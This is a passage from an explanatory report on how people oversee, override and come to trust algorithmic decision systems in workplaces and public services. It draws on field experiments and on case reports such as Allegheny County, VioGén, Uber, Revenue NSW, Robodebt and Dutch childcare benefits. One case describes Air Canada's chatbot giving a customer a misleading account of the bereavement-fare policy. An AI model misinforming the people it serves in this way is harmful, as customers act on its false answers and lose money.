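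The workers had incentives to increase sales. According to the university's earlier summary, HKUST (2022), they said they did not follow the advice mainly because it involved extra work. That sounds more like a complexity deviation than a judgement that the advice was wrong. High-performing workers were particularly likely to ignore the advice.

Kawaguchi also asked some workers to predict how well new products would sell, and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting point. These workers became slightly more willing to follow the advice, and this time high performers were more likely to follow it. In the laboratory, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people use an imperfect model more readily if they can adjust it. Because Kawaguchi's workers fill the machines, their forecasts may also contain useful information about products with no sales record, and later sales can correct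 bad guesses.

Workers who adopted the vending machine advice avoided using it on the busiest machines. A company that compared sales where workers followed the advice with sales where they ignored it would therefore be comparing quieter machines with busier ones, a problem that random assignment avoids.

Experience and colleagues also influence whether people follow advice. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* examined software that helps drivers choose where to go. Drivers were less likely to follow it when it contradicted their own experience of that place and time, or when other drivers were doing something else. Either could be a good reason to ignore the software, for example if a driver remembers that a station is always empty on Sunday evenings, but the other drivers may also be wrong.

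Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but the losses on mature and declining products were larger.

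One plausible explanation is that a tool trained on past sales has little data on a new product, while a merchant may already have heard from garages that demand is rising. The merchant has less to add for a part that has sold steadily for ten years. The retailer could allow overrides only for growing products, but it would need to test that rule on new data.

### When software hands out the work

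Workers may prefer software to a manager for some decisions. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes an experiment that Bing Bai and colleagues ran in an Alibaba warehouse in 2019 with 50 pickers, who collect products from the shelves. Half of them got each list of items from a manager, and the other half got theirs by scanning a bar code. An algorithm produced all the lists, and the researchers made sure that neither group had harder ones.

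Over two weeks and nearly 4,500 lists, the pickers who scanned the code were 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after the researchers allowed for differences in workers, time of day and workload. They also considered the process fairer. The largest gains came from workers who cared most about fairness.

Pickers may have suspected the manager of giving easier lists to friends, a reasonable worry in many warehouses. Here the manager had no power to do so, so the difference in perceived fairness cannot have come from the lists. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, the extra trust was unwarranted, because it would have been just as high if the algorithm had been unfair. Receiving a list from a manager also differs from scanning a code in other ways. For instance, it may feel like being watched. The researchers warn that 50 workers is a small sample, although a second field experiment gave similar results.

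The type of decision may explain why this seems to conflict with the survey in which most employees wanted people to have at least an equal say in decisions at work. The survey question also covered hiring, promotion and pay, where an employee may want someone to recognise her particular strengths. A picker who is given another 20 items to collect may only want the same treatment as everyone else.

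Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare penalties against companies that break the rules. The agency randomly gave some analysts cases chosen by their managers and others a list from an algorithm designed to balance workloads and meet deadlines. This changed the actual source of the work, whereas Bai's experiment changed only the apparent source. The data covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

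Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time when managers assigned the work, and the share was about 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm did. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. From daily contact, the managers knew who wrote well, who knew an industry and who coped with deadlines, but the algorithm had no data on any of this. The algorithm was at a particular disadvantage because the agency was hiring dozens of temporary staff, some of whom had not yet been recruited when the agency ran it.

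The researchers separately added suggested completion dates to a random selection of cases. These dates increased on-time completion by about 4 points, mainly where managers had chosen the cases. Neither change affected fines or appeal outcomes, so there was no sign that analysts were trading quality for speed.

The agency replaced the managers' choices entirely, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if managers could have corrected the algorithm's lists. The algorithm also evened out workloads, which may explain part of the loss. But an agency that adopts such software because it looks impartial may lose knowledge that nobody wrote down.

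### Couriers and the nearest stop

Couriers' devices log every delivery, so their records are far more detailed than those of managers. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, used six months of data on 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai by Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics division. They estimated the travel time between every pair of stops. For each delivery, they then calculated the quickest order for the remaining stops and checked whether the courier went to the first stop in that order.

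The final analysis covered 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops. Couriers chose the calculated next stop 47% of the time. With two packages left, they chose it 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. With 14 or more packages left, they chose it less than 30% of the time.

Couriers strongly favoured nearby stops, and more so in the evening rush hour. Always going to the nearest stop can make the route longer. Suppose a courier is on a street with one delivery 1 km to the east, another 4 km to the east and a third 1.5 km to the west. If she always goes to the nearest, she drives 1 km east, 2.5 km back to the western address and then 5.5 km to the last one, a total of 9 km. If she starts with the western address, she can make both eastern deliveries in one trip east and drives only 7 km.

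On the median route, the courier's chosen order had a predicted time 54% longer than the calculated optimum. The average excess was 91%, because some routes were far worse than the rest. It was smaller for couriers with more than 11 days of previous work in the data than for newer ones.

The study measures how far couriers' actual routes differed from a theoretical best route, which Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul calculated themselves. They did not know what navigation tools the couriers had or what advice they saw. A courier who followed her app's directions exactly could still count as deviating if the app recommended a different order, so the remaining 53% of choices cannot be called overrides.

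The theoretical routes may also look better than they would have been in practice, because nobody drove them. On the routes that couriers did drive, the median actual time was 51% longer than the model's prediction for the same stops in the same order, so the theoretical routes might have overrun too. Searching for the lowest predicted time also tends to select routes whose times the model has underestimated. The researchers had no data on customers or packages, so a courier who crossed town to reach an office before it closed would look inefficient.

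If the couriers knew about traffic that the model missed, the routes that looked slowest on paper should have tended to finish faster than predicted. The researchers found no such relationship. This counts against traffic as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out other local knowledge, such as when a particular customer is at home.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest showing couriers only two or three possible next stops, so that they still feel they have a choice but cannot make a very bad one. Nobody has tested this on the couriers. Hiding the rest of the route might also keep a courier from noticing that the software's order makes no sense.

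Li and Phillips (2018), in *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, compared a year of deliveries by a large soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States with the company's planned order of stops. Dieter, Caron and Schryen report in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing* that the drivers did not follow the plan in three out of four deliveries. Li and Phillips found that customers' ZIP codes were very useful for predicting deviations. Drivers with more customers to visit were more likely to leave the plan and lengthen the route.

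The link with ZIP codes would be expected if drivers knew details of particular streets, such as where a lorry can park. The link with the number of customers looks more like an effect of complexity, because a long plan is harder to follow. Both kinds of deviation may be present, and the total of three in four does not show the share of each.

Dieter and colleagues accept that route records alone cannot separate drivers' knowledge from personal preferences. To build better routes from past ones, they assume that habits shared by many drivers mostly reflect knowledge, because preferences differ from person to person. The Shanghai data gives some reason to doubt this, since couriers there shared a preference for nearby stops that seems to have made their routes longer. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a similar pattern among radiologists, who tended to take quicker tasks first and became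 less productive as a result. Software trained on such records could learn the bad habits along with the useful knowledge.

### Call screeners who resisted faulty scores

Some of the most encouraging field evidence on human oversight comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county introduced software that uses public records to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of the authorities later removing a child from the home is high enough, the software labels the investigation mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

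The county later discovered that a fault had made the software read some of its data as zero, so screeners had seen some wrong scores. Researchers could not ethically have set this up as an experiment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% to investigation if the score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest in that range, which gives some support to the screeners' decisions.

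Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all reports labelled mandatory to investigation, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they were only somewhat more likely to resist a wrong label. Some of the investigations that followed a wrong label may have been justified anyway, since a correct score just below the threshold still indicates a high risk.

The screeners may not have realised that a score was wrong, but they had heard the call and could open the original records, so they could judge the family for themselves. For reports that should have carried the mandatory label, they ordered investigations about equally often however low the displayed score was. They still took some account of the software. They investigated 58% of such reports before it was introduced and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

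De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could see the records, had time to read them, and had gained experience before the software existed. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the screeners had good epistemic access, which a caseworker who never sees the payslip lacks. New screeners who have always worked with a score might also do worse, but the study could not test this.

The software gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing the data behind each score might have exposed the zeros. It might also have led screeners to think they didn't need to open the original files, and they would then have missed more errors.

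In the study, a correct score is the one the software would have produced with the right data, which can still be a poor prediction. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones. Even so, trained staff with good information corrected for many of the system's mistakes, and Green's doubts about human oversight need to allow for such cases.

### Police and risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. Officers enter answers to questions, such as whether the attacker used a weapon, and the software produces a risk level. A higher level brings more protection, which can include patrols near her home and monitoring of the attacker. Officers can change the level if the evidence warrants it, but they accepted it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls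 domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), which reprints a New York Times report.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes that figure to a 2014 study, and Spanish officials gave the New York Times the same figure in 2024. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, concluded from the figure that the authorities were in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm.

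A judicial review examined the killings of 98 women whom police had assessed with the VioGén software. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The ratings may still have had some predictive value. In late 2024, about 85% of women with active cases had low ratings. If the mix was similar in earlier years and the ratings were no better than chance, about 83 of the 98 women would have had low ratings. Extra protection may also have saved some women with high ratings, which would raise the share of low ratings among those killed.

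For judging oversight, the acceptance rate is less relevant than whether officers had information that should have led them to raise those 55 ratings. Raising 5% of all ratings at random would have included only about three of the 55 women.

Officers can also make a rating worse by overriding it. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded that they saw no risk, without making further inquiries. In September 2020, Spain's National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry because of the poor protection she had received. The officers' decision would look like evidence of independent judgement in a table of override rates.

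Spain has since replaced the system with VioGén 2, whose rules took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information. The 95% figure comes from the old system, so it does not describe how police use the new one.

Active cases rose from 55,000 in 2018 to 107,000 in September 2026, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026). The Interior Ministry is developing another predictive model with new warning signs, including attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and digital harassment. Its introduction will be left to the next government, Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*.

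Fernando Miró, a university researcher whose team is testing AI for the VioGén system, says the ministry will not let an algorithm decide on its own. He told El Español that professionals make the decisions (*VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, 2026). The old system also gave professionals the final say, so a woman can learn little from the rule alone about how carefully anyone will consider her case.

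Officers' workload may matter as much as their authority. In October 2026, the Madrid regional government called for an urgent review of VioGén because four of the eight women killed in the region in 2025 had been rated low risk in the system. It also said there was on average one protection officer for every 100 women, according to Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026). Only 132 of the region's 12,851 active cases had a high or extreme rating. Eight deaths are too few to judge the software. But an officer with a caseload that large knows that raising one woman's rating and protecting her properly will leave less time for the others, and may hesitate even when the evidence is good.

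### What an override rate leaves open

An acceptance rate of 95% means 50 overrides in every 1,000 cases. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 50 of them wrong, and two overseers each review them all. One overrides exactly the 50 wrong decisions, while the other overrides 50 at random, perhaps because she is in a hurry and wants to look diligent. The table shows the expected results for each overseer.

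| | Finds the errors | Chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 2.5 |
| Errors created | 0 | 47.5 |
| Errors left | 0 | 95 |

Both overseers override 5% of decisions, but one removes every error and the other nearly doubles their number. A colleague who approved everything without reading it would leave 50 errors, fewer than the second overseer, so never overriding can be better than overriding 5% of the time.

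Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. If overrides in a benefits office fall from 5% to 2%, the software may have improved, the caseworkers may be tired, or they may have learned that their manager reverses whatever they change. At Alibaba, workers switched boxes less often after the researchers changed the instructions. If an office responded to criticism by telling caseworkers to override at least 5% of drafts, they would probably meet that target whether or not they read more carefully.

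An override rate is informative only when there is also evidence about which decisions were wrong. The car parts retailer could use its profits as evidence, and in Allegheny County researchers could recalculate the scores affected by the software fault. Courts often lack such evidence because nobody learns whether a defendant kept in jail before trial would have returned to court if released.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods to study how judges override an algorithm in bail decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. If a court barred all its judges from overriding the algorithm, most of them would decide more accurately, but defendants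 would lose the benefit of the few who were right to disagree. To keep only the good overrides, the court would have to measure the results of each judge's decisions, not just how often the judge disagreed with the algorithm.

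## Cases in which trust was lost, kept or refused

Case reports follow one system through complaints, court cases and redesigns, so they can show more about why managers distrust their software or why the public turns against an agency, which an override rate seldom shows. Four questions make the cases easier to compare: what the system did, what power its overseers had, what the people affected could do, and what happened next.

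### Amazon's managers and the staffing software

Full Facility Load Balancing, Amazon's program for moving warehouse staff between areas, works alongside other programs. According to HuffPost, DOPLERS calculates how many people a warehouse needs, and Right Link Station automatically records support staff's activity. At first, managers could treat the results as advice, and many ignored them.

Some Amazon warehouses also resisted automation in less visible ways. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting, describes internal documents in which Amazon acknowledged that some warehouses kept too many staff, edited time records to hide hours and exploited gaps in the system.

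Soon after Amazon first tested enforcing the software's decisions, a manager asked in an internal chat for someone to turn enforcement off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes. Managers could stop enforcement, but only by asking someone else, which would be little use if nobody was reading the chat.

Some of the managers' complaints are easy to check. They said that the software's moves sent parcels round the building several times before anyone processed them, and that workers stood idle while the programs synchronised. An engineer could count the parcels that passed the same point twice. It is harder to check a manager's claim that she knows her staff better than the software does, but a worker sent to a station where the work is too heavy for her depends on her manager to object.

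Amazon's planners concluded that manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that the company's roadmaps made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026. Under these plans, Amazon would limit how far managers could depart from the software and would count fewer manual interventions as a success.

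Amazon told Business Insider that the central premise of its story was wrong. It said that its tests were small, that managers still made the decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document and a chat channel with only a handful of managers. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), Amazon has also disputed the projected saving of $193 million a year, which it says came from hypothetical models. All these accounts rely on Business Insider's reporting, so they do not confirm one another.

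### Does measuring accuracy require obedience?

According to Amazon's documents, nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless managers follow it. This is partly right. Suppose the software forecasts that 900 parcels will reach an area in the next hour and recommends six people to handle them, but the manager keeps eight. Amazon can still check the forecast by counting the parcels, but it can't tell whether six people would have been enough.

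Amazon could not settle this by comparing the hours when managers followed the advice with the hours when they refused it, because the two groups would differ, as with the vending machines in Tokyo. Managers probably refuse most often when they expect a rush, so the hours when they refused might look worse even if every refusal was sensible.

An experiment would solve the problem without permanent enforcement. Amazon could select 400 occasions on which the software recommends moving two people out of an area. It would enforce the move on 200 of them, chosen at random, and let the manager decide on the other 200. If the enforced moves saved 300 hours of work but delayed 2,000 more parcels, the company could decide whether the saving was worth the delay. It would also need to count injuries and complaints among the workers it moved.

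Managers would still need a way to stop a dangerous move. Amazon would have to keep the stopped moves in the enforced group when it analysed the results, because they would probably include the software's worst advice, and leaving them out would make the software look better than it was.

If Amazon enforced the software's advice everywhere, it would learn how well its warehouses ran on that advice, but not whether they would have run better with the managers' changes. The company's argument therefore supports enforcing the advice only in a random sample of cases.

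Some useful tests need no enforcement. A manager who refuses to release two people could record why, for example that she expects the parcels to return within 15 minutes, and Amazon could check whether they did. If managers were right about this nine times in ten, Amazon's engineers would know what to fix.

A fall in manual interventions would be much weaker evidence, since managers may just be hiding them better. Hidden hours also make the data wrong. If a manager records eight people as six, the software may appear to have been right that six were enough. Strict enforcement could therefore make the software's accuracy harder to measure.

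### Workers who learn to play the system

Workers also find ways round software. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers, observing their online communities and interviewing 16 of them. Handheld devices and barcodes on products and badges track the work. The records do not always match what workers have done, and someone then has to sort out the difference. For instance, a worker who spends ten minutes clearing up a spill might have nothing to scan in that time.

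Workers develop what they call "tricks" to deal with the tracking. Cheon and Erickson compare these to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where machine operators competed to beat their quotas. The game relieved the operators' boredom and gave them some satisfaction, but it also led them to produce more for the company. In the same way, a warehouse worker can resist the tracking system and cooperate with it at the same time.

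A worker's performance record is a poor guide to her trust. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, describes an Amazon employee it calls Aleah, whose pace an algorithm compares with a target known as the "rate". She doesn't really know how Amazon calculates the rate, but she knows that falling short can lead to coaching and possibly discipline. If she meets the target every day, Amazon can see that she complies, but not whether she thinks the target is fair. She would also struggle to contest the target, because nobody has explained it to her.

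Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common such experiences are, and workers who join online discussions may be unhappier than others. Even so, the interviews show why a company should ask its workers about a system before treating their compliance as acceptance.

### Uber's human reviewers

The dispute at Uber was over whether people had made the decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. Uber used software to look for signs of fraud. When Uber decided that a driver had committed fraud, it deactivated the account, and the driver could no longer earn money through the app.

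Uber said that people made the final decision to deactivate a driver's account. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling in the case, explains that two members of Uber's risk team had to agree before a deactivation. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as human intervention, so it did not treat the deactivation of four drivers' accounts as automated.

The drivers had little chance to defend themselves. They received a notice accusing them of fraud but had no personal contact with Uber, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber called the decisions final and ruled out reactivating the accounts. A driver whose faulty phone made fares look suspicious would have had nobody at Uber to explain this to.

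In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion. It held that, on the facts, the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated and fell under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The two courts drew different conclusions from the involvement of the same two reviewers. The first court relied on the fact that people had made the final decision, while the second examined what their review involved. If both reviewers see only the software's evidence and neither hears from the driver, the second reviewer may add very little.

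Uber had also argued that explaining its decisions would reveal trade secrets, according to Personnel Today. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the appeal court ruled this did not justify withholding the relevant information. The court ordered Uber to tell drivers which factors had counted against them and how heavily. In October 2023 another court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU.

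The drivers won a right to information, which did not itself give them their work back. They needed an organisation, Worker Info Exchange, to bring the case. The dispute has since spread beyond deactivations. A collective action described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* alleges that Uber also breaks the law by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate rides without human intervention. No court has yet ruled on those claims.

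### Seizures that nobody decided on

Revenue NSW collects taxes, fines and debts for the Australian state of New South Wales. It can order a bank to hand over money from the account of someone who hasn't paid a fine, without going to court or warning the person that it is about to do so. The agency issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and more than 1.5 million in 2017–18, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024).

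From January 2016, software ran the process. It applied rules to a database of unpaid fines, and every night it sent the banks a file that typically contained thousands of names. Nobody at the agency had to approve an order.

By this stage a debtor had received at least three notices. Many who complained accepted that they owed the money but objected to how much the agency had taken. Some found out at a supermarket till that they could not pay for their groceries, and others could not buy a ticket home. Debtors could get an initial hardship refund of A$100, but some said staff had told them to borrow from relatives.

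They could also complain to the state's Ombudsman, who investigates public agencies. But they could not object to the lack of a human decision because, as Ombudsman Paul Miller said, "They didn't even know about it". Information Age's *NSW bank raiding AI was unlawful* reports the remark.

The NSW Ombudsman found that the seizures had been contrary to law until March 2019. The Fines Act allowed an order only if the commissioner or a delegate was "satisfied" that the conditions for it were met. The Ombudsman's lawyers and the agency's lawyers agreed that a person has to reach that view by thinking about it.

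In March 2019 the agency added an official to the process. Each day the official received one report on everyone on that day's list, with a row of traffic lights. One green light, for example, meant that nobody on the list was known to be dead. The software had already applied the same rules when it compiled the list, so the lights were almost always green. If they were all green, the official approved the whole batch.

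The Ombudsman also found this process defective as it ran until March 2022, because it did not give officials a clear and complete basis for their decisions or properly record how they reached them. The agency then changed the report to explain in words what each light meant and to require officials to tick a box confirming that they were satisfied. The state's Solicitor General advised that the changed process was lawful, but warned that a court might find it artificial to suggest that anyone could think about thousands of debtors at once. The Ombudsman accepted the advice, although his own lawyers still had doubts.

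A process can therefore satisfy the law and still catch very few mistakes. Suppose a list has 3,000 names, including 30 people in severe hardship whom the rules have missed. The official sees a row of green lights and an attached spreadsheet. She can stop any of the orders, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but she lacks what they call epistemic access, because the spreadsheet may not mention that someone on the list lost their job last week.

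In 2024 Revenue NSW committed to carrying out all the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to the NSW Government. One was to ensure that officials see anything a debtor has submitted about their circumstances before approving an order against them.

### A model that spared vulnerable debtors

In September 2018, while the seizures were still automatic, Revenue NSW introduced a machine-learning model to identify people who should be spared them. It trained the model on about 60,000 people whom staff had already judged eligible for a refund. Anyone who scored above 35% came off the seizure list. A caseworker could then contact the person and offer an alternative to payment, such as drug rehabilitation or an education programme.

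Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who built, ran and regulated the system. Their paper, *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, identifies six approaches that helped the system win acceptance and contrasts them with Robodebt, an Australian federal scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits.

Robodebt used a simple formula, with no machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, even though benefits depended on what that person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while she claimed. The formula assigned her A$1,000 for every fortnight, so it looked as if she had hidden A$13,000 in income. She then had to prove that she owed nothing, perhaps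 with payslips from several years earlier.

| Approach | Revenue NSW | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose that benefits the people affected | Protected vulnerable debtors from seizures | Aimed to raise revenue |
| "Radical honesty" with stakeholders | Discussed its failings with the Ombudsman and legal aid lawyers | Ignored criticism |
| Varied expertise | Had data scientists listen to debtors' calls alongside caseworkers | Did not consult the government's digital agency or the main welfare organisation |
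| Rigorous testing and monitoring | Regularly compared the model with a retrained version | Kept the scheme going for three years despite evidence of errors |
| Human discretion | Let caseworkers overrule the model | Told staff to accept the calculations and discourage challenges |
| Support from law and governance | Took legal advice and asked for limits on its own powers | Dismissed doubts about legality |

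Revenue NSW chose decision trees, which staff could trace, instead of neural networks, which might have been more accurate. Its honesty reduced trust at first, because stakeholders learned about problems they had not known of. Some employees feared for their jobs, so one manager held fortnightly meetings where they could ask awkward questions and were sometimes told that nobody knew the answer yet.

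The public bore most of Robodebt's costs. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), a Federal Court judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Staff who had to accept the scheme's calculations had no meaningful discretion over its decisions, although its defenders had said they did.

Revenue NSW's wider programme of alternatives to debt collection, which relied on the model, won a government award in 2019. In 2021 the state named the model an example of trustworthy AI. Smith and colleagues also point to an 87% fall in complaints after the model was introduced. The NSW Ombudsman's yearly figures make it less clear how much the model contributed to that fall.

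| Year to June | Complaints about seizures | Changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 214 | Automatic seizures began in January |
| 2017 | 118 | Banks had to leave a minimum balance from August |
| 2018 | 96 | |
| 2019 | 40 | The model began in September, traffic-light approval in March |
| 2020 | 28 | The agency suspended the system from late March |

Complaints fell by 186 over the period, but 118 of that drop came before the model existed. The minimum balance, a fixed rule involving no AI or human judgement, may have done more than anything else to stop people finding their accounts empty. The model probably helped too, but the figures do not separate its effect from the effects of the new approval step and the suspension.

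The model's reported accuracy is also hard to interpret. In a 2018 test on 250,000 people, the agency found it 96% accurate at identifying those its staff would have judged vulnerable. If this means 96% of all its classifications were right, the result is unimpressive. The 60,000 people in the training data made up only about 1.5% of the agency's four million records, so if the test group was similar, a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 98.5% of the time. If it means the model found 96% of vulnerable people, the result is much better, but the figure doesn't show how many other people the model flagged.

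Smith and colleagues say that the model's mistakes could not disadvantage anyone, since the worst outcome was that someone escaped a seizure. This is true of people it wrongly flags as vulnerable, but a vulnerable person it misses can still lose her money, and the agency is most likely to miss people it knows little about. She is no worse off than before the model existed, but the agency may make less effort to find people like her if it believes the model has solved the problem.

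Human attention was also uneven. People whom the model protected could talk to a caseworker, while those about to lose money were put on a list that an official approved in bulk. The state was praising the model in 2021, when, as the Ombudsman later judged, that approval process was still defective.

The sixth approach needs a similar qualification. The Ombudsman's office suggested in December 2018 that the agency get outside legal advice on the automated seizures. Almost a year later the agency replied that it had not and saw no need to. It may have taken advice on the model at the time, but a debtor would care more about whether the seizure was lawful.

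### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them why a score was high.

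An official in that position could clear a family, but she began with a suspicion and no particular fact to check, so she might keep looking until she found something. A missing signature that would have meant little in another file could seem to confirm the score.

The authority's repayment rules then turned small faults into large debts. Parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire allowance. For example, a mother who had received €12,000 and was €300 short on her own contribution might have to repay all of it. Officials also refused ordinary repayment plans to many parents whom they accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence.

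In the British survey experiment, people strongly preferred systems that allowed an appeal. The Dutch parents could object and go to court, but for years this gave most of them little protection. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach. Some parents received files with so much text blacked out that they could not tell what they had supposedly done wrong.

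In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The report criticised lawmakers and judges as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month and promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

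Many families came under suspicion for reasons other than a risk score, though accounts often blame the algorithm for the whole scandal. In one investigation, officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped payments to hundreds of parents who used it, which even a perfectly fair model would not have prevented.

Officials reviewed the applications, other officials considered the objections, and judges heard the appeals. For years nearly all of them applied the same harsh reading of the law, so the people at each stage tended to repeat the mistake made at the stage before.

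### An airline and its chatbot

In a much smaller case, a customer relied on a chatbot's answer that no employee had checked. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for its reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after his ticket was issued. The airline did not accept applications after the journey, and the chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy.

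Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied for the reduction afterwards. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay the difference. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal said that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

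The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. Otherwise, customers would have to oversee the chatbot themselves by checking each answer against the company's other pages. Few would do so, and those who did could get the answer from those pages without using the chatbot.

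The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees that brought the total to C$812.02. He had kept a screenshot of the conversation, which made his case much easier to prove than one based on memory. The tribunal was also cheap enough to make a claim this small worth bringing.

The decision fits Ryan's argument that a company remains responsible for its product, but it is not a binding precedent. It also depended on the evidence. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and the airline had given no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully, or had put a clear warning beside the answer, might have a better defence.

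Compensation of this kind can give customers a reason to trust the company even if they don't trust its chatbot. They would have more reason if the company paid without disputing the claim.

### What case reports can miss

Researchers and journalists choose cases because something remarkable happened. Smith and colleagues chose Revenue NSW from a set of eight partly because people had accepted its model, and compared it with one of Australia's most notorious failures. Such a comparison can make ordinary differences look decisive. Suppose government agencies consult critics early on 60 projects but not on another 40, and a tenth of each group ends in scandal. Consultation made no difference to the scandal rate, but anyone who compares a successful project where critics were consulted with a scandal where they were not will probably conclude that it did.

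Hindsight makes this worse. Smith and colleagues relied on people's recollections of the project, and acknowledge that these may have shifted to fit the result. People who worked on an admired project have little reason to recall its unproductive meetings. After a scandal, an old e-mail in which someone doubted a scheme's legality looks like a clear warning, although successful projects may have produced similar e-mails that nobody looked for.

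Public trust is also hard to observe in these cases. For privacy reasons, Smith and colleagues could not identify the debtors, so they inferred acceptance from complaints, news coverage and interviews with people who represent the public. A debtor who has given up on the agency may not complain, and one who was spared a seizure may never learn that a model was involved.

Case reports are better than averages across many agencies at showing how a particular safeguard failed. An average would not have revealed that Revenue NSW's traffic lights were green because the software had already applied the same rules. To find out whether early consultation or honesty generally helps, researchers would have to choose projects before anyone knew how they would turn out, record what each agency did, and wait for the results.

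## How to assess trust and trustworthiness in a working system

To assess an AI system it already uses, an organisation needs to measure how people feel about the system, what they do with its advice, and whether the system and its oversight deserve trust. Each of these is a poor guide to the others. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

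### What people feel

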